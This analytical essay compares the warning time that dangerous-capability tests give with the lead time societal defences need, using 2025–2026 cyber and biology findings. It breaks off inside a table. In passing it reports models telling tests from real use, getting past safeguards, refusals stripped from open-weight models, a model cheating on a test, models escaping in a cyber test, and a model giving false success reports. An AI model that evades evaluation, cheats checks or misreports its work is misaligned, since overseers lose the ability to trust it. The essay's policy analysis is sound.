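# How long societal defences take to prepare, and how much warning dangerous-capability tests give

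## Warning interval, defensive lead time and how to compare them

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether the most capable AI models have skills that could enable serious harm, such as exploiting software flaws or helping a novice make a pathogen. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind run them on their own models, usually before release, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run others. The results help a company decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. People outside the company can also use the results to anticipate what many users, including criminals, may soon be able to do. In principle, this gives them time to patch their systems or stock up on vaccines first.

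Whether defenders have enough time depends on how long several things take, and the comparison can easily be wrong if those durations are measured from different starting points.

### What the testers look for

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines dangerous-capability evaluations by their relation to a capability threshold, which is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will act. Testers can rarely try the harmful act itself, such as attacking a real utility or growing a real pathogen, so they measure performance on proxy tasks and infer how close the model is to the threshold. In a human uplift trial, for example, volunteers attempt a difficult task with the model's help, and testers compare their results with those of people who have only ordinary sources.

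Thresholds can be quite concrete. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives a cyber example in which a model reaches the threshold if it can, 10% of the time, write code that spreads between machines and does damage, such as wiping a server. Company thresholds tend to be less specific. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, summarise OpenAI's framework, in which a "High" model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm and must have safeguards. A "Critical" model could open unprecedented new pathways, and its development halts until protections meet a stricter standard. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025.

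These promises bind the developer, and most of the built-in slack is also meant for the developer. The DeepMind paper describes "safety buffers", in which testers set the alarm a number of months, or an amount of effective compute (training effort, counting better algorithms as well as more hardware), before the threshold. This gives the company time to prepare its own mitigations, but a hospital or water utility gains nothing from the buffer unless someone warns it.

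### Why a finding should buy time

The argument for expecting a useful warning is that the cost of matching a new capability falls over time, so the capability tends to reach a few well-funded developers first and everyone else later. In 2020 the computing needed to train GPT-3, an early large language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

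In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls that period the adaptation buffer. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the best model at the moment, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The frontier stays expensive, but a fixed capability gets cheaper every year once somebody has reached it, so Toner would rather use the buffer to prepare than try to prevent the spread indefinitely. Her suggestions, which she presents as a non-expert's sketch, include retraining infrastructure operators, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

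Toner counts the buffer from an early point, when people can clearly forecast a capability. In 2025 she judged that it had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of doing so. She also acknowledges that the buffer may be too short. If someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, there would be hardly any buffer.

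Bernardi and colleagues had laid out the wider framework a year before. They trace harm along a chain: developers build a capability, it diffuses to users, someone uses it dangerously, an initial harm follows, and the harm has further impact. Measures that act on development or diffusion change the capability itself or who has it. Adaptation, in their sense, takes both as given and works on the rest of the chain. Take a criminal who uses a model to write deceptive emails to a weapons manufacturer's staff:

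- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or costlier, for instance by hiding staff contact details.
- Defence makes it less likely to succeed, for instance by training staff or limiting who can open sensitive files.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The firm might have planted false documents among the real ones, so that whoever buys the stolen files cannot trust them.

Bernardi and colleagues describe societal adaptation as a repeated cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result. Early information gives society more time to complete the cycle, but it does not ensure that anyone acts. In their own example, societies took decades to act against smoking after its effects were widely understood. Research on tipping points in natural systems has run into the same difficulty. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) stresses that an early-warning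 system needs both a skilful signal and a decision-maker able to act on it.

### Where each clock starts and stops

The usual order of events runs as follows.

| Event | What it does to the clocks |
|---|---|
| A model has the capability | The adaptation buffer opens, unless a clear forecast opened it earlier |
| Testers find it | The warning interval starts, on the testers' clock |
| The public learns of it | The warning interval starts, on the public's clock |
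| A guarded product ships | The warning interval ends, if guarded availability is the measure |
| A comparable open-weight model appears | The warning interval ends, if unguarded availability is the measure |
| Attackers use the capability | The attacker uptake lag ends |

The warning interval is the time from the finding that a model has a dangerous capability to the wide availability of that capability. Guarded availability means release as a public product with safeguards against misuse. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months. The attacker uptake lag is the time from wide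 availability until real attacks that depend on the capability first occur, or until they become common.

Defensive lead time is measured separately from the warning interval. It runs from the decision to build a defence until that defence covers a stated share of what it must protect, such as 90% of vulnerable servers.

Real cases will not always follow the order in the table. A company may publish its test results on the day it releases the product, so the public gets no warning before guarded availability. Attackers may also use prompts to get past a guarded product's safeguards before any open-weight equivalent exists. Their uptake lag, measured from unguarded availability, is then negative.

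The finding can come late, because failing a test does not prove that a model lacks a skill. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example. On a standard set of hacking problems, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common class of software flaw. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Dating the warning from the better test would leave out the months when the model already had the capability but the first test had missed it, and a model can reach the public in that time.

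Developers try to guard against this by watching for precursors, lesser skills that should appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that developers can rely on this method. The dangerous skill may appear after the precursor but before the next round of testing, or the two may appear together, and in either case there would be no warning period. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous skills could go undetected before release.

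Some findings are also hard to act on. In 2025 several developers announced only that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, or that further testing would show it had. This was enough for them to add safeguards as a precaution, but a finance ministry that has to justify a vaccine budget may well want stronger evidence.

### The time margin

With the clocks fixed, the comparison is simple arithmetic. Let W be the warning interval, A the attacker uptake lag and L the defensive lead time. The time margin is

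M = W + A − L

The margin, M, is positive if the defence reaches its stated coverage before the attacks begin and negative if it does so afterwards. As an invented example, suppose that a comparable open-weight model appears 5 months after the public announcement of a finding, that attackers need another 3 months, and that the defence takes 12 months to reach 90% coverage. Then M = 5 + 3 − 12 = −4, so the defence is four months late.

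W ends and A begins at wide availability, so their sum is the time from the finding to the attacks. Measuring to the guarded product instead of the open-weight model moves some months from W to A but does not change M, as long as both terms use the same date. The starting point matters much more. If testers in the example knew two months before the public did and told the defenders at once, W would be 7 months and the shortfall would halve.

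The formula also assumes, optimistically, that somebody decides to build the defence on the day the warning interval starts. Each month of delay in deciding reduces the margin by a month, so a six-month delay would turn a four-month shortfall into a ten-month one. If work on the defence is already under way when the finding arrives, the margin is larger, because part of L has already passed.

None of the three terms is easy to forecast, and A may be the hardest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that whether a new capability helps attackers depends on practical barriers to exploiting it as well as on its technical potential. For dangerous capabilities, it recommends planning on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared does far more harm than building evaluation infrastructure too soon. That reasoning supports using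 low estimates of W and A.

### Why one number is too crude

The margin uses a single date for each defence, even though protection builds up over time. Firms install a software fix over weeks or years, and some never install it, whereas a new vaccine protects nobody until the first doses exist.

Write C(t) for the share protected t months after the decision, and let attacks begin at month T, which equals W + A if the decision comes at once. The share still exposed at that moment is 1 − C(T). If h(t) is the monthly harm that attacks would do were nothing protected, the total harm is roughly

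H = ∫ h(t) · [1 − C(t)] dt, counted from T onwards.

Two invented defences both reach 90% coverage at month 12, with attacks starting at month 8 as in the example above, so both have a margin of −4 months. The first has protected 80% by month 8 and climbs steadily to 90%. The second stays at 10% until a factory opens at month 12, then jumps to 90%. If h is constant, the first lets through the equivalent of 0.6 months of unopposed harm between months 8 and 12 (an average exposure of 15% over four months). The second lets through 3.6 months' worth, six times as much.

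A positive margin can also be misleading. If the first defence reached 90% at month 6, the margin would be +2, but a tenth of the targets would still be unprotected when attacks began. The expression for H assumes that attacks fall on protected and unprotected targets alike. Attackers who can tell which targets are unprotected will attack those, and the harm will be larger than the average implies. With an engineered pathogen, one successful attack might be enough to cause severe harm.

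A defence can lose its value while people are still building it. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) addresses this by dividing a crisis scenario into successive points in time. For a measure that a government could not deploy early, planners find the last point before the measure becomes less effective or its side effects get worse, and ask whether the government could deploy it by then. This gives each measure its own deadline, which seems more useful than a single deadline for all of them.

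There is a more basic reason not to read too much into a negative margin. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that when AI systems change faster than people can assess the changes and respond, the lag does not by itself show that safeguards are failing, because existing restrictions may already cover the change and a developer can hold back deployment until a response is ready. They are writing about controls on deployed AI systems, but the point also applies to society's defences. A network that already isolates its critical machines starts with C well above zero, and postponing a release lengthens W. The argument from postponement is weaker, because a developer cannot delay a rival's open-weight model.

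### What is known about the defences themselves

The margin does not measure whether a defence works once it is in place, and the evidence on that is thin. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to adapt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, defines it more broadly as the ability of societal systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Against AI-assisted cyberattacks, two-step login helps a firm resist, dividing a network into sealed segments helps it absorb an intrusion, and offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom. Incident reporting helps others adapt.

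They call such efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyber incidents are relatively mature, while software for detecting AI-generated content is still at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against harms that involve AI. Funding has begun, but known spending is still small compared with investment in AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has awarded seed grants of up to £200,000 each, and at most £4 million in total, for projects to safeguard societal systems, while private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support.

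Bengio and colleagues drew their examples of resilience measures from historical precedents that did not involve AI. Estimates of defensive lead time have to rely on the same kind of record, such as how long people took to patch, vaccinate or legislate against other threats.

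## How long after a test finding a capability becomes widely available

Developers and governments have announced only a few dangerous-capability findings with dates precise enough to measure the warning interval, all of them in 2025 and 2026. Developers seldom publish when their testers first saw a result, so the intervals here start from the public announcement. Each would be longer, by an unknown amount, if it started from the testers' first result.

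### From the finding to a guarded product

| Skill and model | Finding announced | Guarded public release | Days between | Comparable open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices with biological weapons (ChatGPT agent) | 17 July 2025 | Same day | 0 | Date unknown |
| Helping novices with biological weapons (Claude Opus 4) | May 2025 | Same day | 0 | Date unknown |
| "High" in cyber (GPT-5.3-Codex) | 5 February 2026 | Same day | 0 | GLM-5.2, 16 June 2026 |
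| Building software exploits unaided (Claude Mythos Preview) | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | 16 | GLM-5.3, late August 2026 (disputed) |
| Possibly "Critical" in cyber (GPT-6 Astra) | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 27 | None dated |
| Advanced security research (GPT-6 Cyber) | 5 November 2026 | None by 2 December | At least 27 | None dated |
| Breaking into a hardened network (GPT-6 Astra) | 1 December 2026 | 3 September 2026 | −89 | None dated |

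OpenAI and Anthropic published their biology findings when they released the products, which left no time to prepare between the finding and the release. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf, as High in biology from the day of release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, meant for models that might help people make biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The public had one earlier hint, in February 2025, when the system card (the published safety report) for OpenAI's deep research tool included the "on the cusp" warning that Toner took as the start of the adaptation buffer. A health ministry that acted on that forecast had about five months before ChatGPT agent appeared.

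GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, followed the same pattern. OpenAI classed it as High in cyber and released it on the same day, about eight weeks after a vaguer warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* covers that December 2025 warning, in which OpenAI said that coming models might reach High. OpenAI cited scores on capture-the-flag problems, a kind of hacking exercise, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

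Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release, offering it for defensive use instead (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). This delayed general access to similar capabilities by much less than Anthropic's own release schedule would suggest. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days later, and it did about as well as Mythos Preview on the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) 32-step simulated network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) cites both models as showing some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing.

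Whether 16 days is the right figure depends on the skill. A social-media post reproduced by Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, lists scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Someone worried mainly about exploit-writing might therefore prefer to end the count at a later model.

Anthropic released its own general-access model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 63 days after the Mythos announcement. Anthropic had modified it to be less effective at hacking, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. That same month, the US government blocked foreign access to the model and Anthropic suspended it worldwide for about 18 days, an episode covered in South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*.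 So a company or government can take a guarded product off the market, but GPT-5.5 had already been out for weeks.

OpenAI gave its longest formal notice with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cyber, and the rollout began 27 days later. GPT-6 Cyber was announced on 5 November for selected customers of OpenAI's security programme, and its guarded interval has not ended, so the length so far is a minimum. Leaving out such cases would make the typical interval look shorter than it is.

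### A finding that came three months late

AISI published its cyber test results for GPT-6 Astra on 1 December 2026, when the model had already been on sale since September. The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had modern defences and no deliberately planted route for an attack. Each model started with network access but no login credentials, and had to obtain the administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) for the research department's systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

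OpenAI had given the public a general warning in August, but until December the public had no evidence that a product already on sale had this particular skill. The evidence may have come late partly because it takes a long time to build a hard enough test. AISI's specialists spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to remain unsolved for at least a few more months, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian news report. The models solved it on the first attempt. If test-building stays this slow while models improve, late findings will become more common.

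Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats to the result. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff watching for intruders, some Windows defences were off, and a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards.

### Why a guarded release is not attacker access

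Testers switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do. A criminal with an ordinary subscription uses the model with its safeguards on, so it may refuse, and the company may notice the pattern of requests and close the account. UNIAN reports that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the one AISI tested, and that users need separate verification to reach its cyber functions. AISI points out that an attacker who gets past these safeguards must still find a way into a real network and avoid or outpace the people defending it.

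It is harder to establish how well safeguards hold up. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple methods of getting round safeguards worked between 64% and 100% of the time against GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but did not work against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and a determined attacker would also try more sophisticated methods. The comparison supports treating the release of a model with safeguards as the earliest date on which attackers might obtain a capability. The likely date is somewhere between then and the release of an open-weight model with the same capability.

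Users can strip safeguards from open-weight models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that GLM-5.3 originally refused requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, but its refusal rate dropped to 6% after Anthropic altered it to remove refusals. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that an earlier Z.ai model should worry defenders more than Mythos because criminals can run it privately and use it throughout an attack.

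Tom's Hardware points out that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. I don't expect this to hold attackers back for long, because they can rent the computers.

AISI estimated that a full run on its simulated corporate network cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. The closed Claude models it compared them to cost roughly $85 per run.

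### How far open-weight models trail

AISI's July study is the most careful public attempt to measure the gap in cyber. The institute took two open-weight models that were contenders for the lead at release, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for the closed model that each one matched. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the open-weight model's.

It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as reverse-engineering a program or exploiting a website, which ranged in difficulty from work for a technically minded novice to work for someone with ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

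The second was the 32-step network, called The Last Ones, on which a model has to complete a whole attack across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier in cyber even when it was released.

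AISI therefore estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The evidence for the upper figure is weaker, because AISI has few simulated networks and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly shorter.

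Other estimates are similar, although the lag seems longer for general ability than for hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), likewise matched the model's cyber skills to Opus 4.6, from February. GLM-5.2's overall abilities matched only GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which makes the general lag six months. CAISI had earlier put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind across several fields, according to Signal and Syntax, a site that summarises AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates a general lag of four months.

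OpenAI announced the finding about GPT-5.3-Codex on the day it released the model, 5 February, so the lag is also the warning time. GLM-5.2's weights came out on 16 June, 131 days later, or a little over four months. Anyone who had acted on OpenAI's December warning would have had about six months.

Biology has no comparable measurement, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. CAISI's general comparison allows a rough guess. GPT-5.2 is newer than ChatGPT agent, so if biological skill keeps pace with general skill, an open-weight model had reached ChatGPT agent's level by June 2026, at most 11 months after July 2025. This estimate depends heavily on that assumption, which may not hold because a developer can leave biological material out of a model's training.

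### After the jump in April

A lag can be measured this way only after an open model has caught up. GLM-5.2 matched a February model in June, but that result did not show how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, and AISI warned readers not to assume that it did.

The next evidence came from Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly and published their assessment on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

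Whether the capability had become widely available depends on the standard used. Kimi K3 met a standard of one success in ten, like the threshold in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, less than four months after the Mythos announcement, but it fell far short of the best closed models. One success in ten is also weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The gap was clearer in exploit-writing. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is running code of the attacker's choice, which Kimi K3 never achieved in 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it in 20 on average.

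### Did GLM-5.3 catch up with Mythos Preview?

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for about two weeks because of the cyber risk. By the end of September, Anthropic had concluded that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". If that is right, the unguarded interval for Mythos Preview was a little under five months.

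The best evidence for Anthropic's view is its own run of ExploitBench, reported in Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be chance. Tom's Hardware reports that on a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos 6%, while Kimi K3 and a newer DeepSeek model never succeeded. Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, offers some outside support, describing how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert, who has often defended open models, accepts that GLM-5.3 crossed the Mythos threshold but questions how much harm follows.

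The opposing evidence comes mostly from tests of longer attacks. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios, and it completed three. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that closed models first showed this progression with GPT-5.2, in December 2025. That would make the lag more than eight months.

CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports Z.ai's claim that its model scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower at turning them into attacks (54.4% to 78.0%). Nobody had independently verified these scores. They also don't show whether Z.ai had matched Mythos Preview, the predecessor to Mythos 5 that Anthropic announced in April, because a model can trail Mythos 5 badly and still equal Mythos Preview.

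Both companies also have something to gain. Z.ai wants customers to think its model rivals a restricted American one, and Anthropic sells closed models and campaigns for regulation. Claims of parity predate GLM-5.3. In July, SecureWorld's *Alert* claimed in its headline that GLM-5.2 matched Mythos at finding bugs, although AISI and CAISI placed that model's wider cyber skills at the level models had reached in February.

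Together, the tests suggest that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits but probably not at carrying an attack through many stages. A software company deciding how fast to fix flaws should assume it had less than five months. The interval may have been longer for an organisation worried about an AI agent moving through its whole network unaided.

The release also shows that testing the open-weight model itself gives little notice. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 about two weeks after announcing the model, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 gave four days' notice. Defenders therefore need to start preparing when tests find the capability in the closed model.

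### The restricted frontier in November

Later in the year, the evaluation company Vals compared open-weight models with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners. Vals built two simulated corporate environments. In the first, a model had to break in through a public website. In the second, it had to compromise one company to reach another. According to Mediafax's summary of a WIRED report, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's model met 73%.

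Those percentages are averages over the two tests, according to *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, an article on the Russian technology site The Geek. In the harder environment, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's met 21 (68%). If the two tests count equally, DeepSeek's model must have been slightly ahead in the easier one, by roughly 78% to 75%. As in AISI's tests, the open model kept up on the shorter problem and fell behind on the longer one. DeepSeek's model also cost much less, at $2 to $3 an attempt against $17 to $46 for OpenAI's.

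Two simulated environments are a small sample, and a gap in percentage points does not show how many months apart the models are. Still, the result suggests that a model restricted to approved users may not be far ahead of models anyone can download. But Vals's figures do not cover the more capable GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI announced in the same month.

### Values to use for the warning interval

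For guarded availability, the median warning interval across the seven cases is zero, counting GPT-6 Cyber's unfinished interval as a long one. The completed intervals range from about minus three months, meaning the capability was available before the test finding, to plus four weeks. The longest would be nine weeks if the end point for Mythos Preview were Fable 5 instead of GPT-5.5. Forecasts gave more warning than test findings, with about eight weeks before GPT-5.3-Codex and five months before ChatGPT agent.

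Five months is a reasonable central value for unguarded availability in cyber, with a range of about four to nine. Only two findings in the table have an open-weight date, and one of those is disputed, so the estimate relies heavily on AISI's and CAISI's comparisons of models. There are too few data in biology to give a central value.

All seven findings concern models from two American companies, two findings concern the same model, and the open-weight dates depend on what one Chinese company, Z.ai, chose to publish. If Z.ai and its Chinese rivals stopped releasing weights, the time between a test finding and an open-weight model with the same capability could lengthen abruptly. The measured time has shortened since 2025, which is a reason to plan on four or five months instead of nine.

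## How long criminals and states take to use a new AI capability

The length of the attacker uptake lag, from wide availability to real attacks, depends on which of three moments ends it:

- The first documented use is the earliest attack that investigators can tie to the capability.
- Repeated use begins when skilled groups, such as state hackers and organised criminals, rely on the capability in one campaign after another.
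- Routine use begins when ordinary criminals do the same, usually with a tool that somebody else built.

A water utility that a foreign state might target has to be ready for the first attack that uses a new AI capability, while an insurer with thousands of small clients can worry mostly about when such attacks become routine. The documented date of either will be later than the real one, because somebody has to notice the attacks, find signs of AI in them and decide to publish.

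### Why attackers can be quicker than firms

Firms take years to absorb a new technology because they have to build products around it, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to spread through the economy at this pace, but they make an exception for misuse in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that an attacker can do harm without going through organisational adoption.

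Attackers can also put up with unreliable tools. A hospital could hardly use software that fails nine times in ten, but a criminal who tries it on 20 separate targets has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰). Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) describes attackers who run models at someone else's expense by stealing AI accounts or hijacking cloud computers.

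Several things still hold attackers back. They need enough skill to direct the model and notice when it is wrong. Using a closed model leaves a record that could help the police. Criminals also make no money from breaking into a system until they find something to sell or hold to ransom. Skill and fear of detection probably matter most for the first use of a capability, while price, ready-made tools and profit probably matter most for routine use.

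### The first documented attacks

The clearest dates come from attacks with Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets its Claude models write and run programs with little supervision. Anthropic made it generally available on 22 May 2025. Anthropic says a criminal used it in July, about two months later, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them.

An espionage campaign that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 followed in mid-September, just under four months after the general release. Anthropic disclosed it that November and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Claude's output also included false reports of success, so the operators had to check its results.

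Anthropic named the tool but not the version of the model, so the starting date is debatable. The delay was almost seven months if counted from the preview of Claude Code in February 2025, or six weeks if counted from the release of Claude Opus 4.1 in early August. The account comes from a single company, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to check it.

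It took longer for criminals to be caught with an AI-built exploit for a previously unknown flaw. In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign found that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of 15 known flaws when given their descriptions, but 7% without them, according to ITPro's *AI’s use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*. Fifteen months later, the security company Forescout tested 50 models, and most failed to write working exploits. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation* reports that Forescout also found no clear evidence of real attackers reliably using AI to discover and exploit new flaws.

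Ten months later, on 11 May 2026, Google announced that a criminal group had planned mass attacks through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), Google Threat Intelligence Group's analysts say they have high confidence that the criminals used an AI model, though probably not Google's own Gemini, to help find the flaw and write the exploit. They base this on the style of the code, which contained long tutorial-like notes and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. A careful criminal would delete such traces, so investigators may miss later cases.

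The attack may never have worked. Google told the software's maker about the flaw, and the maker issued a fix. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own errors probably also hindered the attack.

Nobody has said publicly which model the criminals used, so the exact lag is unknown. GPT-5.5 had been on sale for only 18 days when Google made its announcement, and by then Google had already worked with the software's maker. The criminals therefore seem more likely to have used an older model, which would mean they did not need the jump in ability that testers found that April.

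### Repeated use by skilled groups

State hackers started using AI as an assistant fairly early. In February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4's release, Microsoft and OpenAI reported that groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had been using OpenAI's models for research, translation and simple programming. OpenAI described much the same pattern in October 2025, when it said that attackers were using AI to speed up their old methods and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models.

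Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that by November 2025 attackers had begun using malware that calls on an AI model while it runs. iAfrica's *Google Warns of Rising AI Use by State-Backed Hackers in Late 2025* reports that in February 2026 Google found groups from the same four countries using AI to research targets and write more convincing phishing messages. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a suspected Chinese group that had used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. A North Korean group had meanwhile sent a model thousands of prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them, work that Google thinks would be impractical at that scale without AI.

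Google's September report described a criminal campaign in which several AI agents worked together and could collect thousands of stolen logins in six hours. But Financial Express notes that people were still involved in the attacks and that many of the techniques were still being tested.

The first documented attack run by an AI agent took place in September 2025, and within about a year skilled groups had carried out several. These groups already had the expertise and the money. Getting access to the best closed models was harder because developers watch for misuse, and a market has developed to get round this. Google Threat Intelligence Group found professional services that resell anonymous access to premium models, and automated systems that open new accounts as old ones close.

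### Routine use, and the case of cloned voices

In July 2025, ordinary criminals had little reason to adopt AI for serious hacking. All 16 open-source models in Forescout's test performed poorly, and the "underground" models that criminals could buy were unstable and awkward to use. On criminal forums, enthusiasm for AI came mostly from beginners, while experienced members played down what it could do.

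The tools have improved a great deal since then. By October 2026, Lambert (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, was discussing companies that offer models with their refusals removed as an online service, so customers don't have to modify and run one themselves.

Making a profit may now be the larger obstacle. In *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, a researcher at Hacktron, which sells AI-based security testing, argues that stolen source code and customer data are hard to turn into money, whereas cryptocurrency and AI credits are worth something immediately. This fits the October 2026 attacks on Plex, a media server that people mostly run at home. Within about a day of a public write-up of its flaws, attackers were installing cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's machines. Nothing in the public accounts indicates that they needed AI.

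Criminals already know how to make money from fraud, so they can adopt a useful AI tool for it with very little preparation. Microsoft reported in October 2025 that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written phishing emails, compared with 12% for ordinary ones.

Voice cloning has a longer record of misuse. In 2019 a fraudster apparently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive and took about $243,000 from a British energy firm. Such cases stayed rare until January 2023, when ElevenLabs opened a cheap and convincing voice-cloning service to the public. The company acknowledged misuse within weeks, and by March the US Federal Trade Commission was warning families about calls that used cloned voices of their relatives. A year after the launch, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues.

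Total losses rose much more slowly. Americans reported losing about $2.6 billion to impostor scams in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024. These figures cover every kind of impostor scam and omit unreported losses, so losses from cloned voices could have grown quickly without showing in the totals. But reported losses did not suddenly double when the tool appeared. Criminals may have used cloned voices partly to replace older tricks that already worked.

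### Choosing a value for the lag

| Use | Tool widely available (guarded) | Attack or warning | Lag |
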